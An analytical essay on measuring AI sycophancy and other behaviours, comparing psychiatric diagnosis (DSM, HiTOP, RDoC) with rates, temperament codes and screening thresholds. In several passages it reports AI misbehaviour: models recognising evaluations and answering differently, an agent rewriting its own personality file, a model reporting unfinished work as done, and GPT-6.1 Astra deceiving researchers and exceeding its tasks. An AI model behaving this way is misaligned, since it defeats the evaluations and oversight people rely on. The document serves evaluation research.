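| A "supportive friend" persona | That persona in several products | 45% | present |
| One conversation | Nine replies to a customer who wants a refund | 0% | absent |

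All four marks are correct, but they call for different actions. The shop can rewrite its system prompt, but only someone with access to the weights can retrain them. A diagnosis of the weights would be the most useful to someone choosing a model, but it is also the hardest to establish, because the tester has to sample from all the ways people might use the model.

An agent can change while its weights stay the same. Hazel_OC, the agent behind eight of the cases in *M-CARE*, could edit a file describing its personality. Jeong reports that the file changed 14 times in 30 days and that the agent made 12 of those changes itself, including deleting the phrase "eager to please". If the edits made it less deferential, a first-week diagnosis of the agent would have been out of date by the fourth week, even though a diagnosis of the weights would still have held. Jeong also describes a main agent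 that hands tasks to a subagent running on the same weights, with less memory and fewer permissions. If the subagent does worse work, examining the weights won't explain why.

### Splitting up the variation

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides the variation in a set of scores by source. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains how to apply it to language models that grade text. The theory works equally well for measuring the models themselves.

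Suppose a tester gives several models the same prompts under the same system prompts and scores each reply for sycophancy from 0 to 100. The invented figures below show how the variance in scores might divide. They leave out rater error and any interaction between prompts and system prompts.

| Source | Variance | Share | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 40 | 13% | Some models are more sycophantic in general |
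| Prompt | 60 | 20% | Some prompts draw more sycophancy from every model |
| System prompt | 20 | 7% | Some instructions make every model more sycophantic |
| Model × prompt | 60 | 20% | Different prompts bring it out in different models |
| Model × system prompt | 40 | 13% | An instruction affects some models more than others |
| Sampling | 80 | 27% | A model answers the same prompt differently each time |

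Write V for each variance, with m for model, p for prompt, s for system prompt and e for sampling. If the tester averages over nₚ prompts, nₛ system prompts and nᵣ runs of each combination, the reliability of the models' ranking is

reliability = Vₘ / (Vₘ + Vₘₚ/nₚ + Vₘₛ/nₛ + Vₑ/(nₚnₛnᵣ)).

The formula omits the general effects of prompts and system prompts because every model received the same ones, so these effects can't change the ranking. They do matter for a label with a cut-off, since a provocative set of prompts can push every model over it. For such a label, the tester adds Vₚ/nₚ + Vₛ/nₛ to the denominator. The next table compares three ways of allocating 100 replies per model.

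| Design | Reliability for ranking | Reliability for a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 1 system prompt, 100 runs | .28 | .18 |
| 100 prompts, 1 system prompt, 1 run of each | .49 | .39 |
| 20 prompts, 5 system prompts, 1 run of each | .77 | .68 |

For the last design, the ranking figure is 40 / (40 + 60/20 + 40/5 + 80/100) = .77.

A tester who runs one prompt 100 times would probably not notice the problem. Another 100 runs would rank the models almost identically, with an expected correlation of .99, because any effects specific to that prompt and system prompt would be the same both times. Kishore shows this with simulated grades for 120 short texts. Repeated runs with one prompt and one grading model agreed closely, at .93, but reliability was only .74 when differences between prompts and between grading models were counted as error. Averaging five runs raised reliability to .78, while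 averaging four grades from two prompts and two grading models raised it to .88.

Adding prompts does not reduce variation from other sources. In the invented example, a tester who uses a single system prompt can never get above .50 for ranking, however many prompts they use, because the model × system prompt part stays at 40. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Averaging within one design reduces the error from test items, wordings and repeats, but not the effect of choosing a particular temperature (the setting for randomness) or scoring method. To reduce that effect, researchers have to average over several designs.

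Averaging also hides differences that users may care about. Suppose two models have an average sycophancy score of 10, but one scores 10 on every prompt, while the other scores 0 on nine prompts out of ten and 100 on the tenth, which is about medication doses. The formula treats this variation across prompts as error because it makes the ranking less reliable, but a hospital would want to know about it first.

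### How much of the score belongs to the model?

How much a model's results vary with the prompt depends on what is being measured. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) sampled models' answers repeatedly to separate the sources of variance. For originality, the choice of model accounted for 41% of the variance, prompts for 36% and sampling for 11%. For fluency, the figures were 51%, 4% and 34%. With a fixed number of samples, someone measuring originality would therefore learn more by adding prompts, while someone measuring fluency would learn more by repeating the same ones.

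*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) reports a much worse case, a score meant to show whether a model internally distinguishes tests from ordinary use. The score compares the model's activations on prompts that announce a test with those on prompts that read like ordinary requests. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and tested all 36 pairs on four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. With one pair of prompts, reliability was .018. Unlimited test items would have raised it to just .021, whereas unlimited prompt pairs would have raised it to .541.

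Of two earlier studies, one found that this score rises as models get larger and the other found that it falls. Noël got both results from the same four models by changing the pair of prompts. The models were small and closely related, so there was little real difference to find, and the score describes activations rather than behaviour. Sycophancy scores may well be more stable, but a tester can't know that from one set of prompts.

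Low reliability can come from models scoring alike rather than from a bad test. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), safety calibration had a reliability coefficient of .60, while all the other traits reached .80. The raters didn't disagree unusually often about safety calibration, but nearly all the models scored close to the maximum, so there was little difference between them to measure.

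Some newer models are also far less sensitive to wording than older ones. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure payment of 5 to 15 tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They asked about each payment 50 times to find the amount at which the model was indifferent. Then they reworded the question, reversed the options and added irrelevant details. Gemini 3.8 Flash's indifference point hardly moved. Claude Opus 5's moved by about 0.9 tokens across the rewordings, even with the most extreme fifth excluded, and by 1.5 tokens when all the payments were presented together instead of one at a time. Opus 5 was the least stable of the four current models compared. The paper's text calls it the most stable, but the paper's figures measure spread, so a higher figure means less stability.

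Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are steadier because they more often calculate the expected value of each option, which is 10 tokens however the question is worded. If so, the improvement may not carry over to sycophancy, because there is no similar calculation for how much to praise a poem.

### Instructions, language and stress

In Jeong's prisoner's dilemma, competitive instructions cut cooperation between two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 from about 95% to 20%. Neither instruction mentioned betrayal, so the model had to infer that "be aggressive" meant betraying its partner. In Jeong's poker test, Haiku folded 52% of its hands before the shared cards appeared, and 91% when told to play a tight, aggressive style. In chess, it played the Sicilian Defence despite an instruction to avoid it.

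Jeong ranks five games by how much instructions changed the play, from 0.75 for the prisoner's dilemma to 0.10 for chess. He concludes that instructions matter less when there are many possible moves and the model already knows the game well. The lower end of the ranking is less reliable because it depends on how he rescaled the scores. The raw changes were nearly equal, at 0.22 in Avalon (a game of hidden roles), 0.22 in Codenames (a word game) and 0.24 in chess, but the rescaled scores were 0.58, 0.35 and 0.10. The results show that one instruction can transform behaviour in one task while another has little effect in a different task, but they are weaker evidence for his explanation.

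The language of a test may also matter. In another of Jeong's experiments, a Llama model behaved so differently in English and Korean that he calls the difference one of kind, not degree. The experiment covered only one model and had only partial controls, but a tester who has used only English prompts can, with little effort, repeat them in Korean before applying a label to the weights.

Jeong first classified the wide swings in Mistral 7B's survival rate across personas as a disorder. He reclassified this sensitivity as a trait after comparing his survival simulation to a treadmill test. A cardiologist who sees an irregular heartbeat at maximum exertion has seen something real, but wouldn't diagnose heart disease from that alone. Jeong had no new observations of Mistral in ordinary use, so the diagnosis changed only because he reinterpreted the same data.

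Jeong now grades findings by where the behaviour was observed. Behaviour seen only in an experiment is a "vulnerability", behaviour in a limited release is a "provisional disorder", and a "confirmed disorder" requires impairment and harm in unrestricted use. This grading would have prevented the mistake with Mistral. It works poorly for rare and dangerous behaviour, because a diagnosis can't be confirmed until someone has been harmed, and the purpose of testing for such behaviour is to find it before then.

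### Pushback in ordinary use

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of guidance conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't, according to Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Anthropic drew these from a sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026, and a Claude model judged whether each one contained sycophancy. If the symptom counted as present when more than 15% of conversations were sycophantic, the same Claude models would have it when users pushed back but not when they didn't.

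Part of that difference may come from the scoring. One of the grader's criteria was whether Claude kept its position when challenged, which Claude could fail only if the user challenged it. People who push back may also bring harder problems. To isolate the effect of pushback, a researcher would need to take the same conversations and add an objection to half of them.

Sycophancy was common in conversations about relationships (25%) and more so in those about spirituality (38%). Anthropic also suggests that pushback helps explain the rate for relationships, where users pushed back in 21% of conversations, versus an average of 15% for other topics. But if pushback raises the rate of sycophancy by nine percentage points, that difference would add only about half a point. Most of the gap between relationships and other topics must have another cause, such as the model being given only one side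 of a quarrel, which Anthropic also mentions.

Anthropic used these results to train Claude Opus 4.7, then gave it the opening parts of real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Opus 4.7 had to continue as if it had written the earlier replies. In conversations about relationships, its sycophancy rate was half that of Opus 4.6. This is a treadmill test in Jeong's sense, and it's a good way to compare versions, but the rates don't show how often either model is sycophantic in ordinary use.

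### Personality tests and behaviour

Researchers have tested the repeatability of AI personality scores more often than that of sycophancy scores. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes giving a model the same questionnaire again (test-retest reliability) from giving it a reworded version that should measure the same thing (parallel-forms reliability).

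Models score fairly consistently when nothing about the test changes. In *PTCBENCH* (2026), the intraclass correlation for a single assessment ranged from .67 for GPT-4o mini to .96 for Gemini. When the researchers first placed the models in a described situation, it fell from .96 to .86 for Gemini and from .87 to .79 for Claude. Rewording the questions can reduce consistency more. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that scores on standard questionnaires varied widely when researchers rewrote the questions, and less when they only added a line of role-play.

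A model can also be stable over time but change with its instructions. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a study that tested GPT-3.5 Turbo's personality every two weeks for about four months, across two versions of the model. The scores stayed stable, but a prompt that assigned the model a character could still shift them.

Retest correlations need care when comparing models with people, because the human figures also reflect real changes between sessions. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) gives typical correlations of .65 to .85 for short personality questionnaires in humans, and .63 to .69 for its own simulated respondents. The researchers reran their model with everything fixed except the random sampling, so its answers varied about as much from chance alone as people's do from chance and real change combined.

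A model may answer a questionnaire consistently without its answers predicting how it behaves. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han and colleagues found that models' self-reported traits did not reliably predict their behaviour in tasks. Giving a model a persona changed its self-reports as intended but had little or inconsistent effect on its behaviour. Hazel_OC reported that it promised action 94% of the time and carried it out 31% of the time. A sycophancy checklist therefore cannot rely on asking a model whether it flatters people, and needs to test how the model responds to something like a bad poem.

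### When a model recognises the test

In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini to play a therapy client, then gave them standard psychological questionnaires, either one question at a time or as a complete form. Claude declined to play the client. Given the complete form, ChatGPT and Grok often named the test and then chose answers that showed few or no symptoms, while Gemini generally did not. In one of its modes, ChatGPT scored 12 out of 21 for anxiety when asked one question at a time and 0 when given the complete form.

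The exact scores may not be reliable, because the paper's discussion sometimes links ChatGPT's higher scores to the complete forms, which contradicts its own table. The design also changed two things at once, since a complete form is easier to recognise and lets a model see all the questions before answering any. Researchers could separate these effects by keeping the format the same and disguising the questions.

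Models can often spot tests of other kinds. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Recognising a test may not change a model's behaviour, but if it does, repeating the test won't reveal the problem. A model that has learned to keep disagreeing with someone who says the Earth is flat may do so in every run and still give in to a user who is wrong about a tax deadline.

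Probing a model's activations is not yet a dependable way to check whether it recognises that it is being tested. Noël found that the usual test set contrasts artificial multiple-choice questions with real users' requests, so a probe can separate the two by style without detecting whether the model recognises a test. A more practical check is to compare how often a behaviour appears in tests and in real conversations, though usually only the companies that run the models can measure the rate in real conversations.

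### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates of the GPT-4o update that led the model to flatter users. Within a week, ChatGPT users received three configurations under the same name.

| Date | What "GPT-4o" meant in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Before 24 April | The earlier version |
| 24–25 April | OpenAI rolls out the updated version |
| Late on 27 April | The updated version with a revised system prompt |
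| 28–29 April | OpenAI restores the earlier version |

A tester who diagnosed sycophancy in ChatGPT on Saturday 26 April would have been right. By Monday the product had new instructions, which OpenAI says removed much of the harm, and by the end of Tuesday most users had a model with different weights. The diagnosis remained true of the withdrawn version, and OpenAI could learn from it, but it would have misled someone who read it in May and then opened ChatGPT, because the product name was the same. A diagnosis therefore needs a version number and a date, and even then users may not be able to tell which version they are using.

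This reversal was unusually fast, but updates were routine. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

OpenAI's tests had not caught the problem. The update did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had each looked beneficial but caused trouble in combination. If that is right, OpenAI could not have predicted the result by testing each change separately, just as separate averages for models and prompts can't reveal an interaction between them.

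The number of configurations has also grown by design. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the rollback, OpenAI said that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users and promised a choice of personalities. A tester would have to examine each personality or say which one the label covers.

### People vary too

Someone who favours diagnosing models could reply that people also behave differently in different settings. A child may be restless at school and calm at home, so DSM-5 requires symptoms of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder in at least two settings. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) likewise notes that a person's score on a test of practical skill depends heavily on which tasks they get, so examiners need many tasks. A committee could write a rule like DSM-5's for models, for instance by requiring sycophancy under at least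 three of five standard system prompts.

Researchers can copy a model exactly, change one instruction in one copy, and run both on the same prompts. In Jeong's prisoner's dilemma, ten matches in each condition were enough to show that the instructions caused the betrayals. A clinician who suspects that a patient's job is making him aggressive can't compare him with a copy who never took the job.

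A model can give different answers to the same prompt even with the temperature set to zero, so that it always picks its most probable next token, because small differences in hardware and in how a company batches requests can change the output. *Dating the Model* (2026) reports that some systems also silently insert the current date into the system prompt, which affects test results. A researcher who runs an open model on her own machine can control most of these things. One who tests a commercial product can often request a particular version, but she can't see everything the company adds to the prompt, and the company may later withdraw that version.

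The reply shows that variation between settings is no reason to give up on diagnosis. But an operator can turn a model from cooperative to ruthless by adding a sentence to instructions that nobody else sees, and no employer can do this to a patient. Controlled experiments can establish which instructions have that effect, but not how much each instruction should count in a diagnosis of the model's weights. To decide that, a tester would need to know how often operators use each kind of system prompt, and the companies with those records rarely publish them.

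## Alternatives to a symptom-count label

Models A and B both receive the invented label "excessive accommodation" because each shows four of the eight listed behaviours, but they share none of them. The rates in the table are also invented, and a behaviour counts as present if its rate is 20% or more.

| Behaviour | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer under pushback | 34% | 6% |
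| Gives unwarranted praise | 61% | 12% |
| Accepts a false premise | 28% | 9% |
| Omits needed criticism | 45% | 18% |
| Overstates confidence | 11% | 38% |
| Fails to ask when a request is ambiguous | 15% | 52% |
| Reports unfinished work as done | 2% | 22% |
| Mirrors the user's certainty | 17% | 31% |

### Scores in place of a count

The simplest alternative to the label is the table of behaviour rates. A buyer or regulator can look up the rates for the behaviours that matter to them, and a developer can retrain either model and see which rates change.

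Psychiatry's Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) adds structure to a list like this. A consortium of more than 70 researchers built it by looking for symptoms that rise and fall together in datasets covering more than 100,000 people. Its levels, from bottom to top, are individual symptoms, narrow groups of symptoms, syndromes, broad spectra such as "internalizing" problems, and a general factor for mental ill health. A patient with both depression and anxiety would have two DSM diagnoses, but in HiTOP has a high score on the spectrum that covers both.

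A general score would be almost useless for telling A and B apart on the invented rates. The average across all eight behaviours is 27% for A and 24% for B, so it hides the same difference that the label hides. Scoring two groups of behaviours separately reveals the difference, since A averages 42% on the first four and 11% on the other four, while B averages 11% and 36%. But these groups are invented too. HiTOP derives its groups from correlations in large samples, and there are too few independently developed AI models to derive groups of AI behaviours that way.

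Dalgleish and colleagues report that dimensional scores also appear more reliable than diagnoses, both between raters and over time. The table shows one reason. If B's rate of false completion reports fell to 19% on a retest, B would have only three behaviours and lose the label, but its score would change by only three points.

Psychiatry at the Margins' *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (2026) explains that people who argue about dimensions often mean different things by the word. Some mean any quantity that varies by degree, such as a total on a depression questionnaire. Others also require the items to correlate, and the strictest usage requires the resulting group of items to be distinguishable from neighbouring groups, as HiTOP's "distress" is from its "fear". The rates in the table are dimensions only in the loosest sense. Even a dimension in the strictest sense may give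 no information about causes, so *Beyond DSM Categories* (2026) sets separate standards for describing symptoms, predicting outcomes and identifying a disease process.

A table of separate rates would fit easily in a system card, the report in which an AI company describes its tests of a new model. Readers could compare two releases only if the company used the same prompts and the same grader for both. Anthropic came close to this when it compared Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7 and found that sycophancy in conversations about relationships had halved.

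Detecting smaller changes takes more prompts. Suppose a company reports that unwarranted praise fell from 12% to 9% between releases, using 500 independent prompts for each. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 7 percentage points to a rise of about 1, so the model may not have improved. With 2,000 prompts for each release, the interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a fall of about 1.

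### Ten models and their four-letter types

The Model Temperament Index (MTI) turns scores into a short code, much as the Myers-Briggs test does for people. Jeong first outlined it in *Model Medicine*, with scores from 0 to 100 for researchers and four letters for product managers. *MTI* (Jeong, 2026) then applied a 0-to-1 version to ten small open models. A dash replaces the letter when a score falls between the cut-offs.

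| Axis | What the test does | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactivity | Rewords or reframes a task and measures how much the answer changes | Fluid (F), above .30 | Anchored (A), below .20 |
| Compliance | Pushes against the model's stated opinion for five turns | Guided (G), above .60 | Independent (I), below .30 |
| Sociality | Looks for relational remarks that the task doesn't require | Connected (C), above .25 | Solitary (S), below .15 |
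| Resilience | Adds overload, contradictions and false premises | Tough (T), above .70 | Brittle (B), .70 or below |

The compliance test measures one kind of sycophancy well. The simulated user starts with polite disagreement, then moves on to confident assertion, an appeal to authority, emotional pressure and finally an attack on the model's competence. None of these is a new argument, so they give the model little reason to change its answer.

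Two of the ten models have opposite weaknesses, like A and B. Google's Gemma 2 gave up its opinion in every trial, and Alibaba's Qwen3 never did. But Gemma 2 did better with false premises, keeping 93% of its normal performance while Qwen3 kept 81%, the lowest of the ten. Both still get a T for Tough because the resilience score appears to average three stress tests, and both did well on the other two. If so, a model that handled overload and contradiction perfectly could still be rated Tough with only 15% of its normal performance on false premises.

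The difference between the two models may also be smaller than it looks. All the published rates of opinion change are multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten trials per model. If a model keeps its opinion in all ten trials, its true rate of opinion change could still be as high as 31%.

The letters are less reliable than the scores. Three of the ten published codes don't follow the stated cut-offs. Mistral and Phi-4-mini scored .18 and .22 for sociality and should have a dash, but Jeong gives them an S. Gemma 2 scored .22 for reactivity and should also have a dash, but Jeong gives it an A. If we apply the cut-offs as written, all ten models have different codes, so the code doesn't group any of them. Jeong acknowledges setting the cut-offs using these same ten models, and estimates that moving them by .05 would reclassify two or three models.

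He also concludes that the four axes are largely independent, since no correlation between them exceeded .42 in either direction among the nine instruction-tuned models. With nine models, a measured correlation of zero has a 95% confidence interval from about −.66 to .66, so the axes could be strongly related.

Suppose A's code were AGCT and B's AIST. A buyer could tell from the G that A gives way under pressure, but could not tell from B's code that B reports unfinished work as done, because none of the four axes covers honesty or confidence. The buyer might even prefer B for an unattended job because it looks independent and tough.

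### Sorting by cause

A developer who knows that B reports unfinished work as finished still has to find out why. B may have learned that such reports earn rewards, which would call for new training. Or it may lose track of which steps it has completed in a long task, in which case it would need better memory.

Psychiatry's best-known attempt to study what underlies symptoms is the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), which the US National Institute of Mental Health introduced around 2010. RDoC is a research framework and has no list of diagnoses. Researchers choose a basic function, such as the response to threat or learning from reward, and study it through genes, brain circuits, behaviour and self-report in people with different diagnoses or none.

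Some findings suggest that classifying by cause could improve treatment. According to Psychiatry at the Margins, about 27% of people with depression have raised levels of C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation, and respond better to certain other antidepressants than to the usual SSRIs. About a quarter of people with depression have reduced activity in brain regions involved in cognitive control, and they respond poorly to SSRIs but benefit from cognitive behavioural therapy or magnetic brain stimulation. Yet outside Alzheimer's disease, psychiatrists have no biological marker accurate enough for routine diagnosis.

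For AI models, Jeong's *M-CARE* sorts cases into five classes:

- performance artefacts of RLHF (training on human ratings);
- instructions that override the model's trained behaviour;
- problems of context and memory;
- problems of the model's core identity and its capacity to change;
- stress, methodology and boundary conditions.

The last class groups cases partly by how investigators found them, so it isn't a cause. The other classes could be useful because one symptom can have several causes. A model may invent facts because its training data contained errors, or because its system prompt tells it to answer even when it is unsure. Jeong argues that retraining is an inefficient way to fix a bad instruction, and that a new instruction only relieves the symptoms of a problem in the weights.

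Classifying a case by its cause is difficult because the cause has to be known first. Jeong grades the evidence for each of 20 cases on a four-level scale. Most are on the lowest two levels, one rests on a controlled experiment, and no independent team has replicated any of them. In *Model Medicine*, Jeong lists what a full diagnosis would need: the state of the weights, the behaviour, the instructions and surroundings, how these interact, and how all of them change over time. At the time, only the tool for examining weights was working.

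*Model Medicine* also suggests that if a model misbehaves but its internals look normal, the fault probably lies in its instructions. This inference is risky because a scan for dead neurons or saturated activations could easily miss a habit of flattery, which the model may have learned in training without any such defect.

Experiments are a better guide. To find out why Model A praises weak work, its developer could test the weights from before and after the latest update, both with a neutral system prompt and with the operator's instruction to be encouraging. The rates below are invented, except A's 61%, which comes from the first table.

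| | Neutral prompt | "Be encouraging" |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before the update | 10% | 20% |
| Weights after the update | 15% | 61% |

The instruction alone adds 10 percentage points and the update alone adds 5. Together they add 51, so 36 points appear only in combination. The question of whether the fault lies in the weights or the prompt has no good answer here, but M-CARE's classes would require one. The report should name both causes, and the developer could reasonably fix whichever is easier. Fixing only the prompt would leave other operators exposed to the same problem if they write a similar instruction.

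If nobody has run such an experiment, the entry should say "cause undetermined" next to the measured rate. A successful remedy wouldn't establish the cause either. An operator can often suppress a trained habit with a firm instruction, just as aspirin can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin.

### Networks of behaviours

If Borsboom's network theory holds for Model A, praising a weak business plan may make the model more likely to accept the false sales figures in the next message. The diagnosis would then be a map of such links, with an arrow from each behaviour to the behaviours it encourages.

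Wardenaar and de Jonge (2013), in *Diagnostic heterogeneity in psychiatry*, explain that such maps need data on many symptoms in many people, measured many times. Most studies collect only part of this. Researchers can use a survey that measures everyone once to sort patients into groups or symptoms into factors, but not to tell whether bad sleep comes before or after low mood. With repeated measurements, they can draw a separate network for each patient, then look for patients with similar networks.

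The equivalent for AI models would be long conversations or agent runs with all eight behaviours scored at every turn. Some behaviours aren't possible on every turn. For example, a model can't falsely report finished work when nobody has given it a task. There are also 56 possible arrows between the eight behaviours, and a correlation between one behaviour and another on the next turn could reflect a user who invites both.

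Researchers can get around that last problem by editing the transcript. They copy a conversation in which A has just flattered the user, replace the flattery with a neutral reply in one copy, and let both copies continue. If A accepts false premises less often in the edited copies, the flattery was contributing to that behaviour. Detecting a drop from 30% to 20% would take about 290 conversations in each condition. Testing all eight behaviours this way would take about 4,700 conversations, which is feasible for a large developer, though correcting for testing so many arrows at once would raise that number.

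The next table compares what three readers could learn about A and B from each method.

| Method | Developer | Buyer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count label | Both models have some problem of this general kind | Investigate both | Both passed a published threshold |
| Separate rates | Which behaviours to fix, and whether the fix worked | Which model suits the job | Whether one serious behaviour exceeds a limit |
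| Four-letter type | A yields to pressure and B doesn't | A rough first comparison | Nothing about B's false reports |
| Cause | Whether to change training, memory or instructions | Whether rewriting its own prompt would help | Whether the developer or the operator can fix it |
| Network | Which behaviour to tackle first | Whether long conversations make things worse | Little, unless harm builds up over a conversation |

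A separate rate for each behaviour is the most useful alternative for all three readers and the easiest to produce. The other methods mostly build on these rates, because a developer can't locate the cause of a behaviour, or draw an arrow to it in a causal diagram, without first measuring how often it occurs.

### Plans for the next DSM

The American Psychiatric Association is reconsidering its own manual. Its board set up a committee on the future of the DSM in 2024, and the committee presented preliminary plans at the association's 2025 annual meeting, when formal approval for a new edition was still uncertain, according to Psychiatry at the Margins' *6 Suggestions for DSM-6*. Five papers followed in January 2026. As the American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) summarises them, an assessment would have four parts:

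1. the patient's circumstances, functioning and quality of life;
2. biological factors;
3. diagnoses, at different levels of detail and severity;
4. symptoms that occur across many disorders, such as anxiety.

The committee also wants an online manual with frequent updates. It proposed the name *Diagnostic and Scientific Manual*, partly because the current manual contains few statistics. WBHM's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis* reported that in January the association had set no strict timeline and hadn't settled the title. By May, Psychiatric News' *Four Sessions Will Focus on the DSM in Progress* (2026) described the new name as decided.

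The DSM will probably keep its categories. In an interview for the American Psychiatric Association's *Mental Health Pathfinders*, the committee's chair, Maria Oquendo, acknowledged criticism that the categories are somewhat arbitrary and that the manual relies on a symptom checklist. She proposed supplementing the checklist with information about culture, economic circumstances and neuroscience. Neither that interview nor the January announcement says whether the manual will keep rules such as five symptoms out of nine.

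Critics want the plans to go further. Psychiatric Times (2026) argued in July that they largely overlook whether the diagnoses are valid. Psychiatry at the Margins asks that the manual explain its thresholds, and quotes Spitzer's reason for requiring five symptoms of depression: "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much." Doctors choose a threshold for high blood pressure to manage the risk of heart disease, but the DSM's thresholds don't clearly serve a purpose of that kind.

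The four-part format would suit AI models better than a symptom count alone. A report on Model A could list, in order, its system prompt and typical users, any evidence about causes, the label "sycophancy, severe", and its rates for behaviours below the cut-off. The flexible level of detail would also let a tester who has seen only a few transcripts write "sycophancy" and leave the type and cause for later.

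### The case for keeping categories

Oquendo defends categories on the grounds that doctors have to make yes-or-no decisions. They decide whether a patient has a disorder and choose a treatment accordingly. Similarly, a company has to decide whether to release a model, and a hospital has to decide whether to buy it.

This is a good reason to have thresholds, but a threshold can apply directly to a measurement, as when a doctor prescribes blood pressure tablets from a reading. Different decisions also need different thresholds, and a single label would apply the same one for every buyer. Dalgleish and colleagues point out that psychiatric triage already works by severity, since clinicians have to decide how much treatment to offer as well as whether to offer any.

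A stronger argument for categories is that they help people communicate. A diagnosis gives patients, clinicians and researchers a shared term for a group of symptoms, and lets them find studies of similar cases. Shared terms could help AI developers in the same way. Jeong recounts that when OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, people called the problem sycophancy, an alignment failure, reward hacking or over-optimisation. Someone searching an incident database for one of those terms would miss reports filed under the others.

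The database needs agreed names, but each can name a single behaviour. A reader who sees "Reported unfinished work as done" knows what happened, and an investigator can find every similar case by searching for that name. A search for "Excessive accommodation" would return cases like A's and B's together. A broad label would work better as a heading for browsing, with the specific behaviours listed under it.

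OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can make a yes-or-no decision based on particular behaviours. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed it wouldn't release the model because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

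This decision did not require a syndrome, and a symptom count could have led to a worse one. Under a rule requiring four behaviours, the model would have passed with those three. Deception alone might be reason enough to hold back a model that works unsupervised. To judge whether OpenAI chose the right threshold, an outsider would need the measured rates, the standards, and evidence that the company set those standards before it saw the results.

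### A count as a screen

Doctors often use a symptom score to decide who needs a closer look. The PHQ-9, which is based on the nine symptoms of depression, is a common example. *Two Views on the New DSM-5* explains that a low score may lead only to watchful waiting or supportive therapy, and that the score alone doesn't settle the diagnosis. The DSM itself uses symptom counts to grade the severity of alcohol use disorder, as *Identifying transdiagnostic neurobiomarkers for precision major psychiatric disorders via machine learning* notes.

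A company with hundreds of configurations and time to audit only some of them could use a count of AI behaviours in a similar way. The company would run a short test for each of the eight behaviours and fully audit any configuration with enough positive results. The threshold can be low because reaching it leads only to more testing. The next table assumes that each short test is right 90% of the time and that errors are independent.

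| Positive results needed for an audit | Chance of auditing a model with four of the behaviours | Chance of auditing a model with none |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.8% | 19% |
| 3 | 96% | 4% |
| 4 | 76% | 0.5% |

A threshold of four is poor for a screen because it misses about a quarter of the models that have exactly four behaviours. Three looks better unless audits are very cheap. To check its choice, the company should also audit a random sample of the configurations that passed, since it would not otherwise learn what the screen misses.

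One confirmed case of a grave behaviour, such as deceiving an operator, should trigger an audit whatever the symptom count. The auditors should also receive the eight separate results with the count, because they would investigate model A by arguing with it and model B by checking its files.
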